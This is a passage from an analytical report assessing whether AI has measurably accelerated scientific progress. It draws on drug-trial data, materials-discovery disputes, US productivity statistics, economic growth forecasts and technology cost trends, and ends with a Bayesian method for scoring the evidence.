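| Every step, tenfold | 4 to 7 months | 1 year | 2027 |

If clinical trials keep their present length and drug discovery became ten times faster in 2026, approvals would barely reflect it before 2036. An exceptional drug for a fatal disease could arrive sooner. AI could also raise the number of approvals before then by helping drugs already in trials, for instance by finding suitable patients faster.

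The US Food and Drug Administration's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 46 new drugs by 9 October, a pace of about 60 a year. Most of them probably entered trials around 2016, so they can't reflect what AI models can do now. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) provides a better baseline for the years ahead. It counts 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025 and uses the drugs already in late trials and past success rates to project 70 to 80 launches a year for the next five years, or 350 to 400 in all. A total well above 400 would mean that something had improved beyond what the forecast allowed for. A tenfold pace would mean 700 to 800 launches a year.

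### Signs that should come earlier

Readers can watch the earlier steps instead of waiting until 2036. The dates in this table are rough and based on the assumption that AI shortens discovery to about a year but leaves each trial as long as before.

| Sign | When the AI of 2026 could first affect it | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time from target to first trial | 2027 | Companies report large cuts |
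| Number of Phase I trials started | 2027 | Fell slightly in 2025 |
| Success in Phase I | About 2028 | Higher for AI-enabled drugs at small companies |
| Success in Phase II | About 2030 | No clear difference |
| Time from first trial to approval | Soon, through trials already under way | Rose in 2025 |

Shorter discovery times are the most advertised of these signs. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), from a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies, cites a market report in which companies say they have cut discovery from four or five years to 12 to 18 months. The companies choose when to start counting, and they have little reason to publicise slow projects. Even if the figures are right, a project of about 14.5 years would still take a little over 11, which is 1.3 times as fast.

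Drug development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, according to Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Trials took longer, partly because companies were slow to enrol patients, and the average gap between one trial and the next grew by three months. This is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which did not exist then, but it does show that years of enthusiasm for AI in drug companies had not yet shortened the slowest part of their work.

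### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

As of 18 November, when AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* was last updated, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The number in trials depends on what counts as an AI drug. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis that found 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development (about 1%), and only 24 drugs aimed at a target that AI had found.

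Companies' own counts need even more care. When Insilico Medicine listed in Hong Kong in December 2025, it disclosed more than 30 programmes, of which 10 had permission to start human trials and 7 were in active clinical development. In March 2026 its chief executive told CNBC that the company had developed at least 28 drugs with generative AI, nearly half of them, or about 13, "already at a clinical stage". The two statements may use different definitions, but a reader who saw only the second would think Insilico had almost twice as many drugs in trials.

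*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), the first systematic look at results, found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 had succeeded, compared with a historical success rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase II, the success rate for AI-discovered molecules was about 40%. A 2025 paper in Nature Medicine, which IntuitionLabs quotes in another article, reported that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others and that none had yet got through Phase III.

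*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why the two phases might differ. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI may have become good at designing molecules that pass Phase I without becoming much better at choosing targets. Another explanation, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* credits to Bender and colleagues, is that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are rarer whether or not AI designs the molecule.

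Both rates come from very few drugs. With 21 successes in 24, the true Phase I rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. The FDA's general guide says that about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, and much of the advantage disappears against that baseline. The Phase II comparison also depends on the baseline. A 40% success rate is no improvement on a historical rate of 40%, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook uses an industry average of 29%, and 40% is an improvement on that. PitchBook counted just ten completed trials, presumably in Phase II, and four successes in ten would fit a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

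IQVIA made a fairer comparison, between AI-enabled drugs at small companies and other drugs at companies of the same kind and size. Roland reports that 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, which suggests the AI-enabled drugs were not merely failing later. The sample was small, too few drugs had reached Phase III to analyse, and success rates across the whole industry had not changed.

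If AI raises Phase I success from the historical 40 to 65% to 88%, and later phases stay the same, each candidate becomes 1.3 to 2.2 times as likely to reach approval. This would be a real gain, though ProMarket, an economics publication, points out that trials and the failures within them account for most of the cost of a drug. Choosing better candidates could in principle do far more, but to get ten times as many drugs from the same number of candidates, companies would have to raise the share that reach approval from 6.7% to 67%. That would require AI to predict results in Phases II and III, where there is no good evidence yet that it helps.

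Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, but the treatment did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181, another early AI-designed drug, was dropped by its developers despite a good safety record in Phase I. Whether such a drug counts as a Phase I success depends on whether "success" means passing the safety test or moving on to Phase II.

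#### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib is the strongest candidate for a drug that AI discovered from start to finish. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One of the company's AI systems picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated the molecule.

In a double-blind Phase IIa trial in China, doctors gave 71 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. The rise is striking because the disease normally gets steadily worse. But the trial split its patients among a placebo and three dosing schedules, so each average comes from about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts for years.

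The next trial, Phase III, should settle whether the benefit is real. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient. The company plans to treat about 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after Phase III began if all goes well, which would be in 2029 or 2030.

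A success would show that AI can find a new target and a drug for it. But one drug is weak evidence about the average AI-designed drug, and this one was discovered with AI from several years ago, so it would also be weak evidence about the models of 2026.

#### Zasocitinib

Another drug, zasocitinib, will probably make headlines first. This pill for the skin disease psoriasis has finished Phase III, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the FDA's decision. In two trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same protein, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu.

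News outlets have called zasocitinib AI-designed. Nimbus found it by using machine learning and physics simulations of how molecules bind to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The drug's target was already known. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, told PharmaVoice that he would not call a molecule his company found in 2020 the first AI-approved drug. If the FDA approves it, computation will have helped to produce a better medicine, and patients will benefit. But work on it began around 2016, and the time from then to an FDA decision is about 11 years, roughly as long as other drugs take.

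### What AlphaFold changed downstream

AlphaFold has had longer to show its effects, since Google DeepMind released the program and its first large set of predicted structures in 2021. In its review of AlphaFold's first five years, the company cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy. According to the analysis, researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimentally determined protein structures, and clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold.

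A predicted structure speeds up laboratory work by giving crystallographers a first model with which to interpret their X-ray data. As with other comparisons between users and non-users, the 40% difference may not all be due to AlphaFold. If it is, one of the greatest successes of AI in science made its users about 1.4 times as productive by this measure. That figure leaves out biologists who could skip the experiment because a prediction was good enough, and they may have gained more.

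In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (2024), Jiankun Lyu and colleagues reported a stricter test of one step in drug discovery. They searched large libraries of molecules by computer for ones that might bind to two human receptors, once using AlphaFold's predicted structures and once using structures from experiments. They then made and tested hundreds of the most promising molecules, and similar shares from each search bound. For these receptors, a chemist could have started the search with AlphaFold's prediction instead of waiting for an experimental structure. The time saved comes near the beginning of a project that takes another decade to reach patients, and clinical citations can rise long before the number of treatments does.

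### Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

In materials science, too, AI has been better at proposing materials than at showing that they are useful. Google DeepMind compared the output of its GNoME system to 800 years of knowledge. The system produced 380,000 candidate crystals that it predicted to be stable. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the crystals were close variants of known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

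Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the crystals that outside laboratories had made independently, which suggest that GNoME can identify stable crystals. This evidence doesn't address Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection, because a stable crystal is only a candidate material until someone measures a useful property in it. A battery maker, for example, needs to know how well the material conducts ions, whether it survives a thousand charges and what it costs to make by the tonne.

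On the same day in November 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues at Berkeley reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays, and another program identified what the product contained from the X-ray pattern. When an attempt failed, the software proposed a new recipe.

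Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues went through the A-Lab's products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. The automatic reading of the X-ray patterns was often poor, and the predictions ignored disorder. For example, the computer may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly alternating positions. In the furnace, the metals may instead mix at random over those positions, often forming a compound that chemists already know. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can be similar enough that a program reports the new compound when the lab has made the known one.

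Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do on its own. He has a good case for that narrower claim, because the robots chose recipes, carried them out and learned from failures around the clock. But the A-Lab's headline number was a count of new compounds, and the objection applies directly to that count. Identifying the products had become the bottleneck, and a robot laboratory needs to check its products as quickly as it makes them.

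### The materials study that MIT disowned

A year later, a paper seemed to fill the gap between predicted materials and useful ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that had given an AI design tool to 1,018 scientists, choosing at random which teams got it first. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

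The paper offered the evidence that people on every side had been missing. It studied a real company, used random assignment and followed the results through to products. It also reported that the best scientists gained most and that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work, which gave people worried about AI a reason to cite it too. Two eminent MIT economists praised it publicly, including Daron Acemoglu, who is usually sceptical of large claims about AI and productivity.

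In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the research as a whole, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy. The author had left the university. The paper's figures are not usable as evidence in either direction, though articles from before May 2025 still repeat them.

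The reported gains looked believable partly because they were smaller for patents than for materials, and smaller still for products. Gains shrink in a similar way in genuine data on software developers, and people easily accept a pattern they expect without checking it. Readers could not tell which company had supplied the data, and no second team had access to them. A randomised design makes a study strong only if the experiment took place as described. When a result is this welcome, someone independent should confirm that the data exist before anyone builds on it.

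### Whether intelligence can speed up the experiments too

Amodei's answer to all these delays is that a much more intelligent system would also improve the experiments and trials, partly by finding drugs that work well enough to need only small, quick trials. Zasocitinib is a useful test of this claim because it works very well. About 15 patients in each group would usually be enough to show that a drug clears the skin of 70% of patients when a placebo does so for 12%. Takeda, the company developing zasocitinib, still tested it in trials with nearly 3,000 patients.

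Companies run large trials partly to find rare harms and to see whether the benefit lasts. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 patients, but only a 3% chance among 30. Even a more effective drug must be tested on many patients to reveal side effects that rare. Regulators accept less safety data when a disease is deadly, as rentosertib's 320-patient Phase III trial suggests, so Amodei's argument works better for lung fibrosis or cancer than for psoriasis.

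His argument about time is stronger. Psoriasis patients show a clear benefit within 16 weeks, so three trials in a row need not take much more than a year of treatment. Yet seven years will have passed between the identification of zasocitinib and the FDA's decision. In rentosertib's Phase III trial, each patient takes the drug for one year, but the results will come 37 months after the first dose. Recruitment takes up much of the other 25 months, even though each centre has to find only about seven patients. IQVIA also says that enrolment and the gaps between trials slow development. Better organisation, with or without AI, could remove a good part of this waiting, because none of it comes from how fast the disease develops.

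It is unclear whether AI will make drug development more productive. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Over the same period, scientists' tools and understanding of biology improved enormously. So past gains in capability have not made drug development more productive overall, although it might have become even less productive without them.

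Automated laboratories are meant to relieve the shortage of experiments that scientists report in surveys. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds AI research systems, told Hall in September 2026 that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. The powerful AI that Amodei describes could direct such equipment, but people would first have to build much more of it.

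Blekhman describes a San Francisco start-up called Capable that announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six parts, the design step, uses AI to invent drugs. The others include fast chemical synthesis, quality control and tests in cells and mice. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory and owed nothing to AI. This slightly overstates the case, because a fast laboratory is more useful when software can supply a new design every day. The gain in speed is also limited, because a one-day test can show whether a molecule reaches the right tissue in a mouse, but not whether it slows a disease that takes a year to develop.

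Blekhman points out that research outside companies like Capable faces delays that no laboratory robot would shorten. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and a university may spend months negotiating the right to share data or samples. Amodei could fairly answer that people made these rules and can change them. If they did, some of the speed-up would have been possible without AI, and that part should not be credited to AI.

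Intelligence could also help by making each experiment more informative. Robin, an AI system from FutureHouse, proposed a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and ranked the options for testing. A reader of Blekhman's essay noticed that the laboratory replaced the cell line and materials in Robin's design with ones that were easier to get. The same reader suggested checking the ranking by testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones, and repeating this over many screens. If the top-ranked candidates succeed more often, the AI is saving experiments; otherwise, it has only given the laboratory a longer list to work through.

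## What productivity and growth figures can and cannot show

Once people start paying for a new drug or battery, it counts towards the national productivity figures, along with every other technology that people buy or use at work. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of the hours that everyone works, including the self-employed.

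Labour productivity rises when workers get better tools, but also when they get more of the same tools. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the gain from having more tools:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year in which hours worked don't change and the stock of machines and buildings grows by 5%. Labour productivity has grown by 3%. If 40% of income goes to the owners of capital, the extra capital accounts for 2 percentage points of that growth, so total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by only 1%. That 1% comes from better technology, better organisation and errors in the data.

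Productivity and growth figures are the broadest measure of technology in use, because they cover most of what people buy and sell. They are also slow, since a technology has to spread to a large part of the economy before it changes a national total. Total factor productivity (TFP) is noisy because it is the growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor from output growth, so any error in measuring output, capital or hours ends up in it.

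### The latest American figures

US labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The first estimate, in November, was 3.6%. Growth was 2.1% in the second quarter and 2.4% over the year to the third quarter.

Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. That is a compression factor of about 1.5 against the 2007 to 2019 rate and almost exactly 1 against the rate since 1947. If technology across the whole economy were already advancing ten times as fast as in 2007 to 2019, and firms were using it, productivity would be growing by about 16% a year, so the figures rule out both being true at once but little else.

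Small effects are very hard to find in this series. Early in 2026 BLS raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Even if the data were perfect, growth would still vary from year to year. If, for example, it typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, it would take about a year to tell a lasting rise of 3 points from chance, and about nine years for a rise of 1 point.

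### Data centres, cheaper work and new technology

AI can raise growth in three ways, and only one of them is what a compression claim promises.

Spending on data centres is the easiest effect of AI to see in GDP figures. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres and their equipment was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Spending on all computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of GDP, roughly twice its average for 2015 to 2022. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI-related developments could be driving about a third of the country's growth. But GDP includes a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later uses it for anything useful.

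More servers per worker can also raise labour productivity without raising TFP. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that the labour productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026. His calculation leaves out the strong third quarter, because the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported it in July, in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026).

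AI can also make existing work cheaper. In March, Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two uses of AI but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Yicai that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. On his figures, that is about a thirtieth of the growth in that period. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find that AI has had a small effect on national productivity, and that most of the recent pickup began before generative AI spread. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which is the simplest explanation for the small effect.

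The most promising sign comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so the extra six percentage points would add roughly 0.4 points to economy-wide growth. However, the sector includes data centres, which need many servers and few staff, so some of the rise may come from the boom in building them rather than from people getting more done with AI.

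New technology is even harder to find in the national accounts. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, point out that the US accounts have no line for AI. Adding a line for inventions that would not exist without AI would be much harder, because statisticians would have to estimate what would have happened without AI for each invention.

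### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, and economists have cited the delay ever since to explain why an important technology may not show up in the statistics at first. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but warn that economies have always taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

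The economic historian Paul David gave the standard account of how slowly electricity raised factory productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the power stations opened.

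*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that official figures can understate productivity growth while firms are adopting a new technology and overstate it later. Suppose a law firm takes ten of its hundred lawyers off their cases for a year to redesign its work around AI. The firm bills 10% less while its lawyers work the same hours, so its measured productivity falls. The redesigned procedures are an asset, much as a new building would be, but statisticians don't count them as output. A few years later the firm bills 20% more than it did before the redesign. Its measured productivity then rises too fast, because the statisticians never counted the investment behind the gain. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

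Furman thinks AI is at this stage. He says some firms have become less productive because they pay people to work out how to use it, most have hardly started, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. But there is some reason to doubt that the dip in productivity hides much uncounted investment that would pay off later. The Japanese research institute RIETI reports, from a survey of executives, that most firms that adopt AI rent it from suppliers and build up little capital of their own. If they mostly pay for subscriptions and leave their work as it was, they are making little of that investment.

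### Why the argument from delay needs a date

The J-curve predicts little or no gain in the 2026 figures if AI is going to transform the economy, but the figures should look the same if AI is going to disappoint. The history of electricity therefore explains why flat figures don't refute a compression claim, but it can't support one, because the same explanation would fit flat figures equally well if the claim were false.

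Speech recognition shows how long people can defend a technology by saying that its benefits are delayed. *Will AI Replace Workers?* (2026), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, describes a program called Dragon NaturallySpeaking that reached 95% accuracy in 1997. After company takeovers and compatibility problems, consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for another twenty years. In 2005 an enthusiast could have replied that electric motors had also taken forty years to produce gains, and nobody could have proved that the gains from speech recognition weren't just delayed too.

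Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon, an economist who expects slow growth, $400 that American productivity would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from early 2020 to the end of 2029 (Marketplace 2025). Growth has averaged 2.3% so far and would have to drop below about 0.8% a year for Brynjolfsson to lose. But the bet doesn't depend on what causes the growth. If Carollo and colleagues are right that most of the pickup came before generative AI, he could win even if AI contributed little. A better bet would also require some evidence that AI was responsible.

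### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to TFP in ten years by multiplying four numbers:

20% of work that AI could affect × 23% of that work where using AI pays × 27% saving in labour costs × 53.5% share of labour in costs = 0.66%

A saving on a small part of the economy can raise total productivity only in proportion to that part's size. "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" first estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, then lowered the figure to 0.53% because the experiments behind it used tasks that were easy for AI. Under either estimate, AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year, a third of what BLS's revision added.

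The method is sound for small changes, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same formula and get 6.8%. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but together they make the result ten times as large. Acemoglu took his 27% from experiments published in 2023, and models can do far more now. But in July 2026 he still expected AI to take over less than 5% of work within ten years.

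His estimate isn't evidence against a compression claim about research, because it leaves out changes to the process of science. He thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years, but accepted in Fortune (2024) that AI could prove him wrong by revolutionising science and bringing new materials and products. AI has since answered some of the most famous questions in mathematics, so his assumption looks weaker, although theorems add almost nothing to GDP.

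### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. If AI systems could do the work, the country could build more workers too. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers would about double output, providing the resources to double them again. Some of the AI workers would do research, so technology would improve and each doubling would take less time than the last.

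Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries. At 20% a year, an economy doubles in less than four years. They think widespread automation followed by such growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century. They find that people who argue that bottlenecks would limit growth rarely show how low the limit would be. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that they are applying economic models to conditions nobody has observed.

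Charles Jones, a Stanford economist (not the Benjamin Jones of the bottleneck model), has tried to calculate an upper limit on economic growth from AI. In 2024 he used growth of 10% a year as a thought experiment. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) report in *AI in Science* that in his newer model with Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40, because the tasks that improve slowest hold back the rest. He also calculates that automating all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. But if that increase came within ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, enough to triple the usual rate.

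### What each view predicts

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's institute, combines several of these views in one model. In its three scenarios, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, depending on how much work AI does. The paper assigns no probabilities to these scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts from five groups, ranging from economists to the general public.

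| Forecast | What it predicts for the United States | Figures so far |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI adds less than 0.07 points a year to TFP | Effect too small to detect |
| Furman | Labour productivity grows about 2.5% a year | 2.4% in the latest year |
| Karger and colleagues, median of each group | GDP grows 2.5% a year by 2030 | Business output grew 2.6% in the latest year |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 than without AI | Too early |
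| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | GDP grows 15% a year by 2030 | Too early |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of tenfold growth by 2100 | Too early |

The data can't yet show which forecast is right. Korinek and colleagues find that nearly all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, and they accept that the unremarkable data of 2026 fit both the modest scenario and the extreme one. If the middle scenario is right, AI should add more than 2 percentage points to annual growth between 2028 and 2030, which would be easy to see in the data. If growth is still about 2.5% in 2030, both of the larger scenarios will have been wrong.

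Even 15% growth would not confirm a compression claim, because nearly all the growth in the extreme scenario comes from AI doing work that people already do. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas take time to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

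The survey suggests the opposite mistake is also possible. In its "rapid" scenario, AI researchers can shorten years of research to months or even days by 2030. Economists who were asked to assume this scenario still forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% a year. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

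### Costs of batteries, solar panels and sequencing

Price and performance data for particular technologies avoid some of these problems because measuring them doesn't require totals for a whole economy. METR plots the unit costs of some of the 66 technologies in a Santa Fe Institute database. The plot uses a logarithmic scale, so a cost that falls by the same percentage every year appears as a straight line. The data end in 2013, so they can serve as a baseline from before modern AI but can't show its effects.

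The table gives longer records for three technologies. The solar figures come from Our World in Data, the battery figures from the research firm BloombergNEF, and the sequencing figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

| Technology | Earlier trend | Average fall per year | Ten years' progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | $106 a watt in 1976, $0.38 in 2019 | 12% | 73% cheaper |
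| Lithium-ion battery packs | About $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, $137 in 2020 | 19% | 88% cheaper |
| Sequencing a human genome | About $95 million in 2001, about $1,000 in 2019 | 47% | 99.8% cheaper |

A break in the trend would mean that costs start falling faster, preferably in many technologies at once. One period of steep decline isn't enough. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $7 million to less than $8,000 between late 2007 and late 2011, when laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at the same time, a change that had nothing to do with AI.

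Prices can also fall for reasons other than better technology. In 2023 a glut of Chinese solar modules cut their price by almost half, a fall that would take about five years at 12% a year. Costs also fall as factories gain experience. Solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total number ever made, so installing them faster lowers their price sooner, with or without AI. A larger fall per doubling would be better evidence of faster technological progress, as would faster gains in performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. A battery material that AI proposed in 2026 would still have to get through testing and into factories, so it probably couldn't affect these trends before about 2030.

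### Progress that GDP misses

Flat productivity figures don't prove that progress is slow, because GDP leaves out much of what makes progress valuable. AlphaFold's 200 million protein structures are free, so they add nothing directly to GDP. Statisticians value the work of universities and government laboratories mostly by what it costs. A laboratory that doubles its discoveries on the same budget therefore adds no more to GDP than before.

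The gap between benefit and measured output is largest in medicine. Suppose the kidney drug from the start of this report works and is cheap. Patients who take it no longer need dialysis, so clinics sell less dialysis, and the drug adds little to output. The patients may gain ten healthy years, but GDP includes only what they earn and spend in that time. Death rates from kidney disease would show the benefit much sooner and more clearly.

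This defence, like the argument from delay, has limits. It works well for a free database or a cheap cure, but badly for a claim that all of technology is advancing ten times as fast. If that were true, firms would buy the better machines and materials, and their output per hour would rise.

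## Which observations separate the two, and how to score them

If deaths from kidney disease fell, most people would agree that medicine had improved, but they could still disagree about whether it was improving faster than before AI. Evidence can settle that disagreement only if both sides say beforehand what they expect to see and by when.

Three hypotheses cover most of the disagreement about a given field. All of them accept that AI is highly capable.

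- Near baseline: the field delivers progress at less than 1.25 times its baseline rate.
- Modest rise: AI has raised the rate to between 1.25 and 5 times the baseline.
- Compression: AI has raised the rate to at least 5 times the baseline, and it stays there for several years.

For a claim with a different factor, that factor would replace the 5. The rate is always that of the whole field. Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, expects that by 2056 a young scientist with AI agents may do in a year what took his generation a lifetime, according to 凤凰网's *诺奖得主：AI将抹平科学家年龄差距 30年后年轻人一年或完成前辈一生工作* (2026). That could come true for thousands of scientists even if slow experiments kept their field's rate near its baseline.

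The modest case needs its own category because many organisations that use AI are aiming for it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Pfizer aims to get twice as many promising drugs through late-stage trials. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, an AI programme with nearly 300 research projects, aims to double the country's research productivity within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*. Both could succeed, and be worth a great deal, even if a claim of fivefold progress in the same fields turned out to be false.

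### How far one observation should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It changes the odds on the claim:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of compression in some field. She decides to check whether the field produces validated results at three or more times the baseline rate in 2029 and 2030. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

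| Hypothesis | Her opinion now | Chance of a tripled rate | Opinion if the rate triples | Opinion if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 30% | 0.6 | 72% | 16% |
| Modest rise | 30% | 0.2 | 24% | 32% |
| Near baseline | 40% | 0.025 | 4% | 52% |

Averaged over the modest and near-baseline cases, the chance of a tripled rate without compression is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and odds of 30 to 70 become 180 to 70, a probability of 72%.

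The absence of an early rise is much weaker evidence. If the field's experiments are slow, she might give a probability of 0.8 to seeing no rise by the end of 2027 under compression, and 0.95 without it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, so her 30% falls only to about 27%. It would be a mistake to treat this result as a refutation, and a smaller mistake to ignore it completely.

Most news about AI in science is about impressive demonstrations. These hardly help to choose between the three hypotheses, because capable AI will produce some under each of them. If the chance of at least one striking result in a year is 99% under compression and 95% otherwise, seeing one raises the probability of compression from 30% to 31%.

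Even a sound result doesn't show how often AI produces such results. Google's Co-Scientist, an AI research system, designed a non-hazardous way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials, and recipes that grew single-layer semiconductors at the first attempt. Independent laboratories confirmed the results, according to *Google's AI Runs Its Own Lab Experiments* (Linford, 2026). But the same headline could have appeared whether AI supplies the field with one such recipe a year or hundreds.

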